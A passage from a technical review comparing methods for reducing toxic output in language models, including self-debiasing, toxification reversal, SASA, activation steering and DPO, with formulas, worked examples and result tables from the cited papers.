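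Δ(w) = p(w) − q(w)

A negative Δ means that the encouragement made the token more likely. The method multiplies p(w) by a factor and rescales the results to sum to one:

factor = 1 if Δ(w) ≥ 0

factor = exp(λ · Δ(w)) if Δ(w) < 0

The decay constant λ sets the strength of the reduction. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.20 normally and 0.30 with the encouragement, and λ is 10. Then Δ is −0.10, the factor is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, and the probability falls to about 0.074 before rescaling. If no other token gained probability in the second run, the others still total 0.80, and rescaling gives this token 0.084.

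In the experiments, Schick and colleagues never let the factor fall below 0.01, because a probability of zero for a correct token would make perplexity infinite. For the token above, constants of 50 and 100 would both give a factor below this minimum, so they would have the same effect. A higher constant matters more for tokens that gain only a little probability.

Because the method uses absolute differences in probability, it can do little to suppress tokens that are very rare or almost certain. If the encouragement raises a rare slur from 0.001 to 0.02, a twentyfold increase, Δ is only −0.019, and a λ of 10 reduces the slur's probability by just 17%. A token at 0.95 can gain at most 0.05, so with the same λ it still has a probability of about 0.92 after rescaling. This may be why one of the paper's examples didn't change at all. After an opening that already contained abuse, GPT-2 XL repeated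 a death threat three times, both with and without self-debiasing at that strength.

Schick and colleagues ask the model for harmful text, rather than harmless text, because language models of the time often misunderstood negation and because a request for harmless text has side effects even when the model understands it. A reader who sees "The following text is not racist:" expects a text that has something to do with race, so a sentence about the weather becomes a surprising continuation. A direct instruction therefore changes the probability of nearly every word, whereas self-debiasing preserves the relative probabilities of all tokens with a factor of 1.

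The method can also target several faults at once. The user runs the model one extra time for each fault's description, then penalizes each token according to the description that raised its probability most.

### How much toxic text self-debiasing removes

Schick and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that had led a range of models to write very toxic text. They targeted all six attributes together and generated text with beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial texts at each step, rather than sampling. The "all six" column averages the rates for the six attributes. Perplexity is that of the altered model on Wikipedia text.

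| Decay constant | Toxic continuations | Average, all six | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 61.1% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| 10 | 45.7% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| 50 | 34.7% | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| 100 | 29.5% | 17.6% | 21.4 |

Self-debiasing at its lowest setting removed a quarter of the toxic continuations with almost no increase in perplexity. The highest setting removed about half but raised perplexity by 22%. Banning 403 words left 44.5% of continuations toxic, about the same as the lowest setting, and combining the ban with self-debiasing at that setting lowered the rate to 36.5%. So self-debiasing prevents some toxic text that contains none of the banned words.

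Keywords worked slightly less well than full descriptions. With eight keywords such as "rude" and "violent" and a constant of 100, the average rate was 22.3% and perplexity was 19.5, both slightly worse than with full descriptions and a constant of 50.

Crowdworkers also rated continuations of 100 prompts at the highest setting. They considered 39.0% of plain GPT-2 XL's continuations toxic and 19.7% of the self-debiased ones. Perspective API flagged more of both (69% and 31%), but the proportional reduction was similar. The crowdworkers found the self-debiased text slightly more fluent and coherent, even though self-debiasing raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia. Beam search tends to produce repetitive text, so some of that gain may come from reducing repetition.

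### Turning the contrast into a change of activations

*Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses the same contrast between two prompts but applies it inside the network. The method runs the model on the text so far twice, once with a negative sentence in front ("The following text is abusive, harmful, negative, obscene, racist, rude and toxic:") and once with a positive one ("The following text is kind, polite, positive, respectful and supportive:"). For each attention head, it subtracts the output under the positive sentence from the output under the negative one, at the last token only. The difference, d, is the direction in which the negative sentence pushes that head's output.

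The method then runs the model on the text without either sentence and moves each head's output v the opposite way:

v_new = v − (1 + ‖d‖)^α · (1 + max(0, s))^β · d

Here ‖d‖ is the length of d, and s is the cosine similarity between v and the head's output at the end of the negative sentence. The correction is therefore larger in heads that the two sentences affect differently, and in heads whose current output resembles their output for the negative sentence. Finally, the method rescales the outputs of each layer's heads together to restore their original total length.

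For a layer with a single head, suppose v is (1, 2), d is (0, 1) and s is 0.5. With the paper's settings of α = 0.4 and β = 0.6, the multiplier is 2^0.4 × 1.5^0.6 ≈ 1.68, and v becomes (1, 0.32). Rescaling v to its original length gives about (2.13, 0.68). The second coordinate shrinks, but the first more than doubles, even though the two sentences didn't differ in that coordinate.

Like activation addition, toxification reversal builds a steering vector from a pair of prompts, but it computes a new vector for each attention head at each token, so the vector depends on the current text. *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (2024) applies a very similar correction but compares the current activation with an average over several negative sentences.

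Leong and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 Large with 7,785 non-toxic and 2,122 toxic prompts, generating 25 continuations of each. The toxicity columns give the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, according to a classifier they had trained to imitate Perspective API. They used GPT-2 XL to compute the perplexity of the generated text.

| Method | Toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Perplexity |
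|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 11.29 | 84.2% | 11.85 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 32.3% | 13.20 | 80.6% | 14.21 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 23.1% | 18.08 | 69.8% | 19.86 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 20.3% | 21.09 | 65.5% | 23.32 |
| Toxification reversal | 17.5% | 13.14 | 62.5% | 13.77 |
| DExperts | 10.0% | 12.55 | 42.2% | 13.59 |

Toxification reversal does better than self-debiasing at every strength, mostly because it raises perplexity much less. DExperts does better than both on every measure in the table, but it needs two extra fine-tuned models.

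Leong and colleagues suspect that the classifier scores DExperts too favourably, because DExperts' extra models may have learned some of the same patterns as the classifier. In a human evaluation with 50 comparisons, three graduate students found the text from toxification reversal less toxic than DExperts' text in 18.8% of judgements and more toxic in 9.4%. This weakly supports the suspicion, but most judgements were ties and agreement between the students was only fair (a kappa of 0.244).

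The positive sentence mainly helped fluency. When the researchers compared the negative sentence with the plain text instead of the positive sentence, toxicity on non-toxic prompts was slightly lower (15.2%), but perplexity rose to 15.76. Most of the effect came from the middle and upper layers. Skipping the bottom 16 of the 36 layers made little difference to toxicity and saved some time.

### A toxicity direction in the model's embeddings

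Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, returned to labelled data but kept the detector inside the model. Their method is called SASA, short for self-disciplined autoregressive sampling. They ran the model on about 2 million online comments and recorded the last layer's activation at the last token of each, which serves as an embedding of the whole comment. They then fitted a linear boundary between toxic and non-toxic embeddings, assuming that both groups have a normal distribution with the same spread. Under that assumption the best boundary has an exact formula:

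w = Σ⁻¹(μ_clean − μ_toxic) / 2

b = (μ_clean + μ_toxic) / 2

The two μ are the mean embeddings, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. This is a difference in means, as in a steering vector, but with less weight on directions in which comments vary a lot anyway. Fitting it doesn't require computing gradients.

While the model writes, SASA computes a margin for each candidate token. If g is the embedding of the text with that token added, the margin is

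m = w · (g − b) / ‖w‖

A positive margin means the text is on the non-toxic side. Softmax turns the candidates' margins into scores that sum to one, and SASA adds β times each score to the token's logit. If two equally likely tokens have margins of 1 and −1, their scores are 0.88 and 0.12. With a β of 2, their logits rise by 1.76 and 0.24, and their probabilities become 0.82 and 0.18.

Adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change the softmax output, so b cancels out and the position of the boundary has no effect. SASA favours the candidate furthest towards the non-toxic side even if every candidate is already well inside it. It therefore isn't a conditional intervention, although it does little when the candidates have similar margins.

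Ko and colleagues prove that the formula gives the best possible compromise between a high expected score and staying close to the original distribution, with β setting the balance. The proof covers only the score, so avoiding harmful text still depends on the accuracy of the linear boundary. High values of β can also change word probabilities drastically. In the paper's worked example, the probability of "even" rises from 0.04 to 0.99.

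The main baseline was reward-augmented decoding (RAD), which adjusts token probabilities with the same formula but gets its scores from a separate trained model. The table shows results for the base model Llama 2 7B. Toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Llama 2 70B computed the perplexity of the generated text. The challenging prompts come from the same part of RealToxicityPrompts that Schick and colleagues used.

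| Method | Toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity | Toxicity, challenging prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 5.14 | 97.4% | 5.28 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 6.9% | 5.65 | 76.5% | 5.92 |
| RAD, β = 300 | 3.9% | 6.08 | 58.0% | 6.86 |
| RAD, β = 500 | 2.7% | 6.41 | 49.9% | 7.33 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 3.5% | 7.34 | 56.9% | 7.03 |
| SASA, β = 300 | 2.3% | 7.54 | 46.8% | 7.17 |
| SASA, β = 500 | 2.1% | 7.59 | 44.7% | 7.20 |

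On the challenging prompts, SASA beats RAD on both measures when each is at its strongest setting. On the non-toxic prompts, RAD is the better choice for most purposes. It reaches 2.7% with a perplexity of 6.41, while SASA has a perplexity of 7.34 even at 3.5%.

SASA also reduced toxicity in an instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from 89.2% to 17.1% on the challenging prompts, a much larger drop than for Llama 2 7B. Ko and colleagues suggest that the drop was larger because the embeddings of models trained to be safe separate toxic from clean text better. That is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways. The paper also doesn't report perplexity for this experiment, so part of the drop may have come with a loss of fluency.

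### Conflicting results for the same methods

Ko and colleagues also ran self-debiasing and toxification reversal on GPT-2 Large with the challenging prompts, and their results are hard to reconcile with those of Leong and colleagues. In their test, self-debiasing with a λ of 10 cut toxicity from 97.6% to 39.4%. On Leong and colleagues' toxic prompts, the same setting cut it only from 84.2% to 80.6%. Toxification reversal did well in the paper that introduced it, but in Ko and colleagues' test it left toxicity at 88.3% and raised perplexity from 6.88 to 45.78.

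The prompts and toxicity scorers differed, but that seems unlikely to explain gaps this large. Leong and colleagues gave self-debiasing a single sentence listing all the faults, whereas the original version uses a separate description for each fault, and this difference could matter a lot. In each paper, the proposed method outperformed self-debiasing.

Both papers do show that self-debiasing at high strengths substantially raises perplexity. In Ko and colleagues' comparison, self-debiasing with a λ of 100 gave 24.3% toxicity at a perplexity of 23.55, while SASA reached 23.6% at 15.40. At weaker settings the two methods were about equal. It is still unclear which of the methods would do best on a new model, so someone choosing between them would have to test them on that model.

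### Judging a partial answer and going back

Self-debiasing evaluates each token using only the text before it. A word that looks threatening at that point may prove harmless once the sentence continues, as "kill" does in "kill the lights", and words that are harmless individually can form an insult together.

*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) has the model evaluate the text it has generated so far. The evaluation guides whether the program rewinds to an earlier point and tries another continuation. The method leaves the weights fixed and needs no human preference data. Like self-diagnosis, it relies on the model's ability to judge text that has already been written, but it can abandon a bad answer partway through instead of discarding a complete one.

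*RAIN* tests its method on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, and its code page plots helpfulness against harmlessness. Measuring both matters because a model could be harmless simply by refusing everything. According to the title of a post about *RAIN* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, the success rate of adversarial prompts fell from 94% to 19%. Those prompts are deliberate attacks, so the result is only indirect evidence about toxic text after ordinary prompts.

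A model's judgements can also replace the labelled sentences in activation steering. *Can Language Models Safeguard Themselves, Instantly and For Free?* introduced AlignEZ, in which the model generates its own pairs of better and worse answers. The method uses these pairs to find directions in the model's activations, then strengthens the desirable directions and weakens the undesirable ones while the model runs.

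### Where training begins

In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu and colleagues also used only what GPT-2 had already learned, but they trained a second model on its output. They fed GPT-2 Large very toxic prompts and collected about 130,000 continuations, then fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on these until it wrote toxic text even after harmless prompts. To generate text, they took GPT-2 Large's k most likely next tokens and favoured those to which the toxic model gave the lowest probability.

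With k at 10, the average toxicity score on very toxic prompts fell from 49.2 to 26.1 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 46.0 for PPLM. The output also became more varied. The experimenters gave GPT-2 Large's own logits zero weight when choosing among the ten tokens, so its tenth choice could easily be picked over its first. One would expect this to increase variety regardless of the text's quality, and the paper has no human ratings or perplexity scores for the detoxified text.

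The toxic model, like the encouraging sentence in self-debiasing, is used to predict what a harmful continuation would look like. In both cases the knowledge comes from the GPT-2 family, and no one had to collect toxic comments. But fine-tuning the toxic copy is gradient training, so the method falls outside self-conditioning as defined here. It is closer to DExperts, with the toxic copy serving as the anti-expert.

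Several later methods train the model that writes the text. In *CMD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had language models produce examples in which a toxic context is first cleaned up and then continued, and trained models on them. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), a model finds and rewrites toxic passages in its own output, and is then trained with Direct Preference Optimization to prefer the rewritten versions. The paper reports that training on this self-generated data better preserves general abilities. *UniDetox* (2025) distils a detoxifying text from GPT-2 XL and uses it on other models, reducing toxicity in OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and Llama 2 7B without new settings for each.

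Training is appealing because the judging is done only once, and the model then runs at its normal speed. Some recent work still avoids training. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) steers text away from toxicity by minimising a score during generation, and it still targets pretrained models that complete text. Among the results above for methods that use a model's own judgement without training, the newest model is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from 2024. Current models are probably much better at recognising toxic text, but these papers don't test whether that makes self-debiasing or toxification reversal work better on them.

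### The extra computation

Steering and damping add little or no computation, but methods that consult the model's judgement have to do more work for each token.

| Method | What the model processes for each new token | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | The text so far | |
| Self-debiasing | The text, plus one copy for each described fault | |
| Toxification reversal | Two copies with added sentences, then the text itself | 12% less than DExperts |
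| SASA | The text, plus a check of each candidate token | 7% more than Llama 2 7B alone, 38% more than GPT-2 Large alone |
| RAIN | The text, plus discarded continuations and evaluations | |
| *Leashing the Inner Demons* | The text, once in GPT-2 Large and once in GPT-2 Small | 42% more than GPT-2 Large alone |

Self-debiasing against all six of Perspective API's attributes means processing seven inputs per token instead of one. A graphics processor can run them in parallel, so the wait may grow less than sevenfold, but all seven still have to be computed. The added sentences also use up part of the context window. Toxification reversal needs three inputs but has to process them in two steps, because it can't correct the activations until it has compared the two prompted versions.

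SASA's formula requires a margin for every token in the vocabulary, which would be very slow to compute. Ko and colleagues adjust only the most likely tokens, and their run on Llama 2 7B took 3.1 hours instead of 2.9. RAD took 5.6 hours, though the researchers had not optimised the code for any of the methods.

The amount of computation RAIN needs depends on how often it discards a draft and starts again. If a model writes four drafts of 20 tokens, evaluates each once and keeps the last, it takes 84 forward passes to produce 20 tokens, a little over four times the usual number. If it kept the first draft, it would need only 21.

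### Faults the model doesn't recognise

All these methods depend on the model's ability to tell harmful text from harmless text. If adding "The following text contains a threat:" doesn't change the model's predictions, self-debiasing has nothing to subtract. Toxification reversal can only suppress the kinds of toxicity that the model associates with the words in the negative sentence, and it may not suit small models, as Leong and colleagues point out. SASA needs the toxic and clean embeddings to be separable by a straight boundary. RAIN uses the same model to write and to judge, so a failure to recognize some kind of harm affects both steps.

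GPT-2 Small's failure at self-diagnosis shows that a model can generate toxic text without being able to identify it when asked. Larger models identify it better, but self-debiasing doesn't necessarily improve with size. Schick and colleagues also tried the method on pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. A model with no preference would favour the more stereotyped sentence in half the pairs. Self-debiasing lowered this share from 60.5% to 56.8% for BERT Base and by about the same amount, from 59.7% to 56.4%, for BERT Large, which is three times larger.

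RoBERTa improved most, from 65.5% to 58.8%. Schick and colleagues think this is because its training data contained more biased text, which made it better at recognising bias. If they are right, filtering toxic text out of the training data could make a model less toxic but also less able to correct the toxicity that remains.

In the same experiment, all three models became slightly more biased on sentence pairs about sexual orientation, which the description fit poorly. In some of these pairs, both sentences are hostile and differ only in their target, so an instruction to avoid discrimination penalises both and can't reliably favour the less stereotyped one.

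The user also has to recognise the fault, because self-debiasing only reduces faults that someone has described, even if the model could detect others when asked about them.

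## Comparing the result with prompting and fine-tuning

Someone who can describe a fault can prompt the model to avoid it, or fine-tune the model if they have labelled sentences. Published comparisons disagree about whether self-conditioning works better than these alternatives. Much of the disagreement comes from mixing the task of adding something to a text with the task of keeping something out of it.

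### Five methods on eight models

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* compares prompting, LoRA fine-tuning and three steering methods: ITI and CAA, which add vectors to activations, and Linear-AcT, which scales and shifts each unit's activation. The researchers tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3 with 3 billion, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of each.

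One task was to add a concept to the text. The 60 concepts were ten categories, such as "vegetable", and five members of each, such as "carrot". Mistral 7B Instruct wrote 400 sentences about each concept. For fine-tuning, the experimenters trained directly on these sentences. For the steering methods, they contrasted the sentences with ones about the other concepts. For prompting, they put an instruction such as "You are an expert of carrots" before the text. Each altered model then wrote 1,000 continuations per concept, up to 100 tokens long, from neutral openings such as "Tell a story."

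The other task was to remove toxicity from text generated after prompts from TET. Here prompting used ten instructions from the AurA experiments, and the other methods used the small sets of toxic and clean texts described earlier.

The judge model described earlier, OLMo 2 32B, scored each continuation for success at the task, for fluency and for following the opening prompt. The researchers asked for the score before the explanation, which matched human ratings better and cut the judge's output from about 150 tokens to 10. The judge's agreement with humans on the presence of a concept (a weighted kappa of 0.779) fell between the figures for toxicity and fluency given earlier. For following the prompt, kappa was only 0.456, mainly because the judge was lenient. If the prompt was "Explain a belief" and the model defined the word "belief", the judge gave full marks and the humans didn't. (On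 30 shared examples, the humans' average agreement with one another was 0.82.)

### Steering loses at adding and wins at removing

On the base models, prompting and fine-tuning added concepts more successfully than the steering methods and produced more fluent text. When steering added the concept, fluency dropped a lot and the text often ignored the prompt. Repetition was a large part of the problem. For example, SmolLM3 wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over when steered towards carrots with Linear-AcT. CAA had the best balance of the three steering methods.

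The order reversed for toxicity, where all three steering methods removed more than prompting or fine-tuning did, often by a clear margin. Several of the paper's authors had also developed Linear-AcT, but its results on adding concepts were so poor that favouritism seems an unlikely explanation.

A bigger problem is that the fluency scores come from the concept-adding experiments, so they don't show how fluent the detoxified text was. The toxicity scores don't show this either, since a model that answered every TET prompt by repeating one harmless word would get a perfect score for removing toxicity. The judge's safety training also made it refuse to rate how well many of these continuations followed the prompt. Other evidence suggests that detoxification reduces fluency moderately. In the *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* experiments, which used the same prompts, CAA without gates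 cut toxicity on a small Qwen model by about three quarters and raised perplexity by about a quarter.

When steered to add a concept, instruction-tuned models scored barely higher than without intervention, and most of their continuations were indistinguishable from the unsteered model's. They stayed fluent and followed the prompt well only because the intervention had done so little. Steering still reduced toxicity in these models, usually at least mildly, though less than in the base models. Since nearly all chatbots are instruction-tuned, this weaker effect may be the study's most important result for using steering in practice.

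### Perplexity missed the damage

The researchers also checked whether measures that take less compute could replace the judge. They averaged each measure over the continuations for each of the 48 combinations of model and method, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. A value of 1 means two measures rank the combinations identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Perplexity, computed with a separate model, had a correlation of 0 with fluency. The type-token ratio, the share of distinct words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency.

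Some of the paper's examples show how perplexity goes wrong:

| Continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated many times | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A literary sentence about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The worst text has the best perplexity score. Perplexity also unfairly penalizes the fine-tuned models, because they wrote in an ornate style with less predictable words. One described the sound of a sock as "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

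The type-token ratio may not work as well in other settings. The main failure in these experiments was repetition, which is what the ratio detects. The instruction-tuned models also tended to write shorter texts, which have higher ratios, so length may account for part of the correlation. For toxicity, the RoBERTa classifier ranked the combinations almost exactly as the judge did (0.96), so a classifier that needs little compute seems good enough to rank methods.

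### How much training fine-tuning got

LoRA leaves a model's weight matrix W frozen and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B is a 4,096 × r matrix and A is an r × 4,096 matrix, where r is the rank. The study used a rank of 2, so an adapter for a matrix of this size has 16,384 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. Linear-AcT has even fewer, with two numbers per unit, or 8,192 for a layer of the same width. The experimenters also tried ranks of 4 and 8 and found no improvement, so the low rank probably didn't limit fine-tuning's performance.

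The length of training is harder to assess because the paper gives it as 30 steps in the main text and 30 epochs (full passes through the data) in an appendix. If the batch size were 8, for example, 30 steps would use 240 examples, about half of the 455 texts for toxicity, while 30 epochs would use each text 30 times. Thirty steps could easily be too little training, and 30 epochs could be too much.

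The experimenters also chose the learning rate, rank and training length by testing how well fine-tuning added concepts such as "carrot", which doesn't show that the same settings work for reducing toxicity. For instruction-tuned models, they presented each training text as the assistant's reply to "Tell me something", whereas in the test the toxic prompt came from the user. If the reply included the toxic opening, fine-tuning taught the model to write toxic openings as well as to follow them with non-toxic text.

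Steering also had a data advantage because it used both toxic and clean texts, while fine-tuning only imitated texts that turn clean. The result is therefore fair evidence about light supervised fine-tuning with a few hundred examples, but it provides little evidence about fine-tuning designed and tuned to reduce toxicity.

Prompting and steering were also at a disadvantage. The researchers used fixed lists of instructions, and they acknowledge that automatic methods for improving prompts might do better. They recommend a search over steering strengths to anyone who uses ITI or Linear-AcT, but they don't describe doing one themselves.

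### AxBench and the survey

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested only adding concepts, but on a much larger scale. They intervened at two layers in each of two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each of the four layers, they sampled 500 concepts, with 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

To test the methods, they had the models follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into the answer. A judge model gave scores from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and the benchmark combined these three scores, a, b and c, in a harmonic mean:

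3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. If any score is 0, the result is 0, so a fluent answer full of the concept gets 0 if it ignores the instruction. An ordinary average would give that answer 1.33.

Prompting came first and fine-tuning second. Difference in means came further behind, ahead of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to split activations into many distinct features. The only activation method competitive with prompting and fine-tuning was Wu and colleagues' own ReFT-r1, which uses gradients to train a direction. They chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the test instructions and measured success on the other half, so an untuned strength doesn't explain steering's poor result.

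The difference in means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, so a direction that detects a concept well can still be mediocre for steering.

The survey by Wehner and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They counted how often activation methods controlled a concept better than the alternatives in published experiments:

| Alternative | Activation methods better | Equal | Activation methods worse |
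|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning | 18 | 3 | 5 |
| Methods that change token probabilities | 5 | 0 | 2 |

They report that activation methods outperformed prompting in 75% of comparisons and fine-tuning in 72%. These percentages are based on totals of 24 and 25 papers, but the rows add up to 25 and 26, which would give 72% and 69%. Activation methods also preserved general abilities better than fine-tuning in eight of 11 comparisons, and better than prompting in four of seven.

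Wehner and colleagues warn that most of these results come from papers about activation methods, whose authors have every reason to tune their own method more carefully than the methods it is compared with. Counting papers also gives AxBench, with its 500 concepts per layer, the same weight as a small experiment. The survey counts some methods that train with gradients as activation methods, so its 75% figure is not specific to self-conditioning as defined here.

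### Why the comparisons disagree

Adding a concept is very close to following an instruction. Prompting a model with "You are an expert of carrots" is more or less asking it for what the judge rewards, and instruction-tuned models are trained extensively to follow instructions. A vector estimated from a few hundred sentences would be unlikely to do this better. Both direct comparisons found that prompting and fine-tuning beat ordinary steering vectors at this task, even though they used different models, concepts and scoring.

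The toxic text that follows an instruction to avoid toxicity pulls the model the other way. In the AurA experiments, helpful instructions also reduced toxicity much less than damping did. It is easier to remove something by steering than to add it. Adding carrots requires pushing the activations to a particular place, while removing toxicity only requires pushing them away from one. If the score measures only the absence of toxicity, any push away counts as a success, even one that damages the text.

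The survey mixes these tasks with others, such as making a model more truthful or more willing to refuse. Its overall percentage therefore depends on which tasks researchers chose and how hard they tried with the alternatives.

For toxic language, the evidence favours steering over a simple instruction, at least on small open-weight models. The evidence that steering beats fine-tuning is much weaker, because the fine-tuning in the main comparison wasn't optimised for the task.

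### Do larger models resist steering?

In the Qwen 3 family, the steering methods became less effective at both adding concepts and removing toxicity as the models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, while prompting improved. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* suggests that larger models may have stronger biases that are harder to change. AurA's results fit this explanation. In both model families that Suau and colleagues tested at two sizes, AurA reduced toxicity less in the larger model.

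A study published in *Science* in February 2026 reached the opposite conclusion. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) quotes the researchers as observing that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". They steered open models, including versions of Llama and DeepSeek, towards 512 concepts such as fears, moods and places.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, had described the method in an earlier version of the work. At each layer, they fit a nonlinear predictor f that estimates from an activation whether a text contains the concept. They then compute the gradient of f at each of the n training activations a, which is the direction in which a small change would alter the prediction most, and combine the gradients into one matrix:

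M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(aᵢ) ∇f(aᵢ)ᵀ

The method refits the predictor using M and repeats both steps several times. The steering vector is the top eigenvector of M, the direction that most affects the predictor's output across all the examples. (If f were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and the method would give the same direction as an ordinary linear probe.) The gradients come from the small predictor, so the language model needs no training. To steer, the user adds the vector, multiplied by a strength, to the output of every layer at every token.

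Beaglehole and colleagues used a different strength for each concept and model. This may explain part of the disagreement, because a fixed strength can be too weak for one model and too strong for another. It can't explain all of the disagreement, because Linear-AcT also became less effective in larger Qwen models, even though it depends much less on a well-chosen strength. At full strength, it moves each unit's activations approximately onto the target distribution, whatever their scale.

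The two studies also measure different things. The Qwen models belong to one generation, so comparing them isolates size better, but there are only three of them. "Newer and larger" combines size with other changes, such as better training data. A larger model may well have clearer internal directions for a concept but also be better at correcting steering that doesn't fit the prompt. Its steerability would then depend on the method, the steering strength and the task.

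The same doubt applies to the claim that instruction-tuned models resist steering. Beaglehole and colleagues steered an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B into Shakespearean English, and GAPS cut toxicity sharply in an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. Instruction tuning probably makes steering harder at ordinary settings, but not impossible. None of these experiments covers the largest commercial models. According to UC San Diego, Beaglehole and colleagues couldn't test their method on closed models such as Claude.

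### What preference training does to the units

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a stronger kind of fine-tuning than the one in the comparison above, because it learns from toxic continuations as well as clean ones. For a prompt x with a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]), where r(y) = log(p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, p_old is the model before training, and β controls how much the new model may differ from the old one. At the start, the two models are identical, so both values of r are 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the clean continuation and halves that of the toxic one, r becomes 0.693 for the clean continuation and −0.693 for the toxic one. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.626.

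Yang and colleagues wanted to know which units this training changes. They studied the layers outside attention, where each unit adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by the unit's activation m, to the layer's output. They trained a linear probe for toxicity on about 560,000 online comments and used its direction w. The product m(v · w) measures how far a unit pushes the output towards toxicity, whereas AurA ranks units by what they respond to.

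The researchers tested the older explanation, that DPO works by suppressing a few toxic units, by changing 256 units in the original model. They chose the units whose vectors were closest to the toxic direction and set them to their average activations after DPO. If these units were responsible, this change alone should have reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did. It accounted for 23.9% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, 3.1% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

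The rest came from small shifts in the activations of the other units, while the vectors v hardly changed. Units whose vectors point towards toxicity became less active, and units whose vectors point away from it became more active. Many units in these models have slightly negative activations, which reverse the direction of their effect. A unit whose vector points away from toxicity therefore adds to toxicity when its activation is negative, and making the activation less negative reduces that contribution.

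Only 52% to 58% of the units pushed less towards toxicity after training, and the others pushed more. When the researchers applied just the helpful shifts to the original model, toxicity fell further than with DPO in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral 7B, but not quite as far in Llama and Gemma.

### Imitating DPO without training

Yang and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without running DPO. Among the 55% of units most closely aligned with the probe, they reduced the size of the activation by 1% in units that add to toxicity and increased it by 1% in units that counteract it.

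A 1% change can have a large effect because toxicity is a small difference between two large totals. For example, some units might contribute a total of 1,000 towards toxicity and others 990 against it, leaving a net 10 towards it. An edit that lowers the first total by 1% and raises the second by 1% changes them to 990 and 999.9, leaving a net 9.9 against toxicity.

The researchers used 1,199 prompts from the most difficult part of RealToxicityPrompts. The toxicity figures below are average scores from the Detoxify classifier. F1 measures how many words the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences share with the originals, so higher is better.

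| Model | Toxicity, unaltered | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, edit | F1, unaltered | F1, DPO | F1, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

The edit matched DPO on Llama and did better on the other three models, though only slightly on GPT-2 Medium. It left perplexity almost unchanged, while DPO roughly doubled it on Llama, from about 7 to 15. But the edit lowered F1 by 5% to 13%, while DPO barely affected it. Yang and colleagues call this decrease slight, which seems an understatement for Llama, where F1 fell most.

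They also picked the 55% setting after comparing several settings on the same measures, but included only one version of DPO. The results therefore show that the edit can match DPO's reduction in toxicity, but not that it is better overall.

A plain steering vector, which subtracts the probe's direction from the last layer's activations, left more toxicity than DPO in all four models. This is a fairly weak form of steering because it acts at a single layer, and the paper doesn't test Linear-AcT or any conditional method. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* doesn't test DPO, and neither paper compares strong steering with strong fine-tuning.

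The edit needs much less data than DPO, which used 24,576 pairs of continuations. The probe needs labelled comments, but the researchers also tried replacing the probe with the average difference between the model's internal vectors for five swear words and for five friendly words, such as "hello" and "peace". This version left slightly more toxicity than DPO in every model at the 55% setting, but less than DPO in Gemma and Mistral at 60%.

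### Removing directions from the weights

A single toxic direction, like a single steering vector, can miss some kinds of toxicity. Yang and colleagues looked for several toxic directions in GPT-2 Medium and found three that matched different groups of toxic words. Most units pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another, so there was no consistent way to decide whether to turn them up or down.

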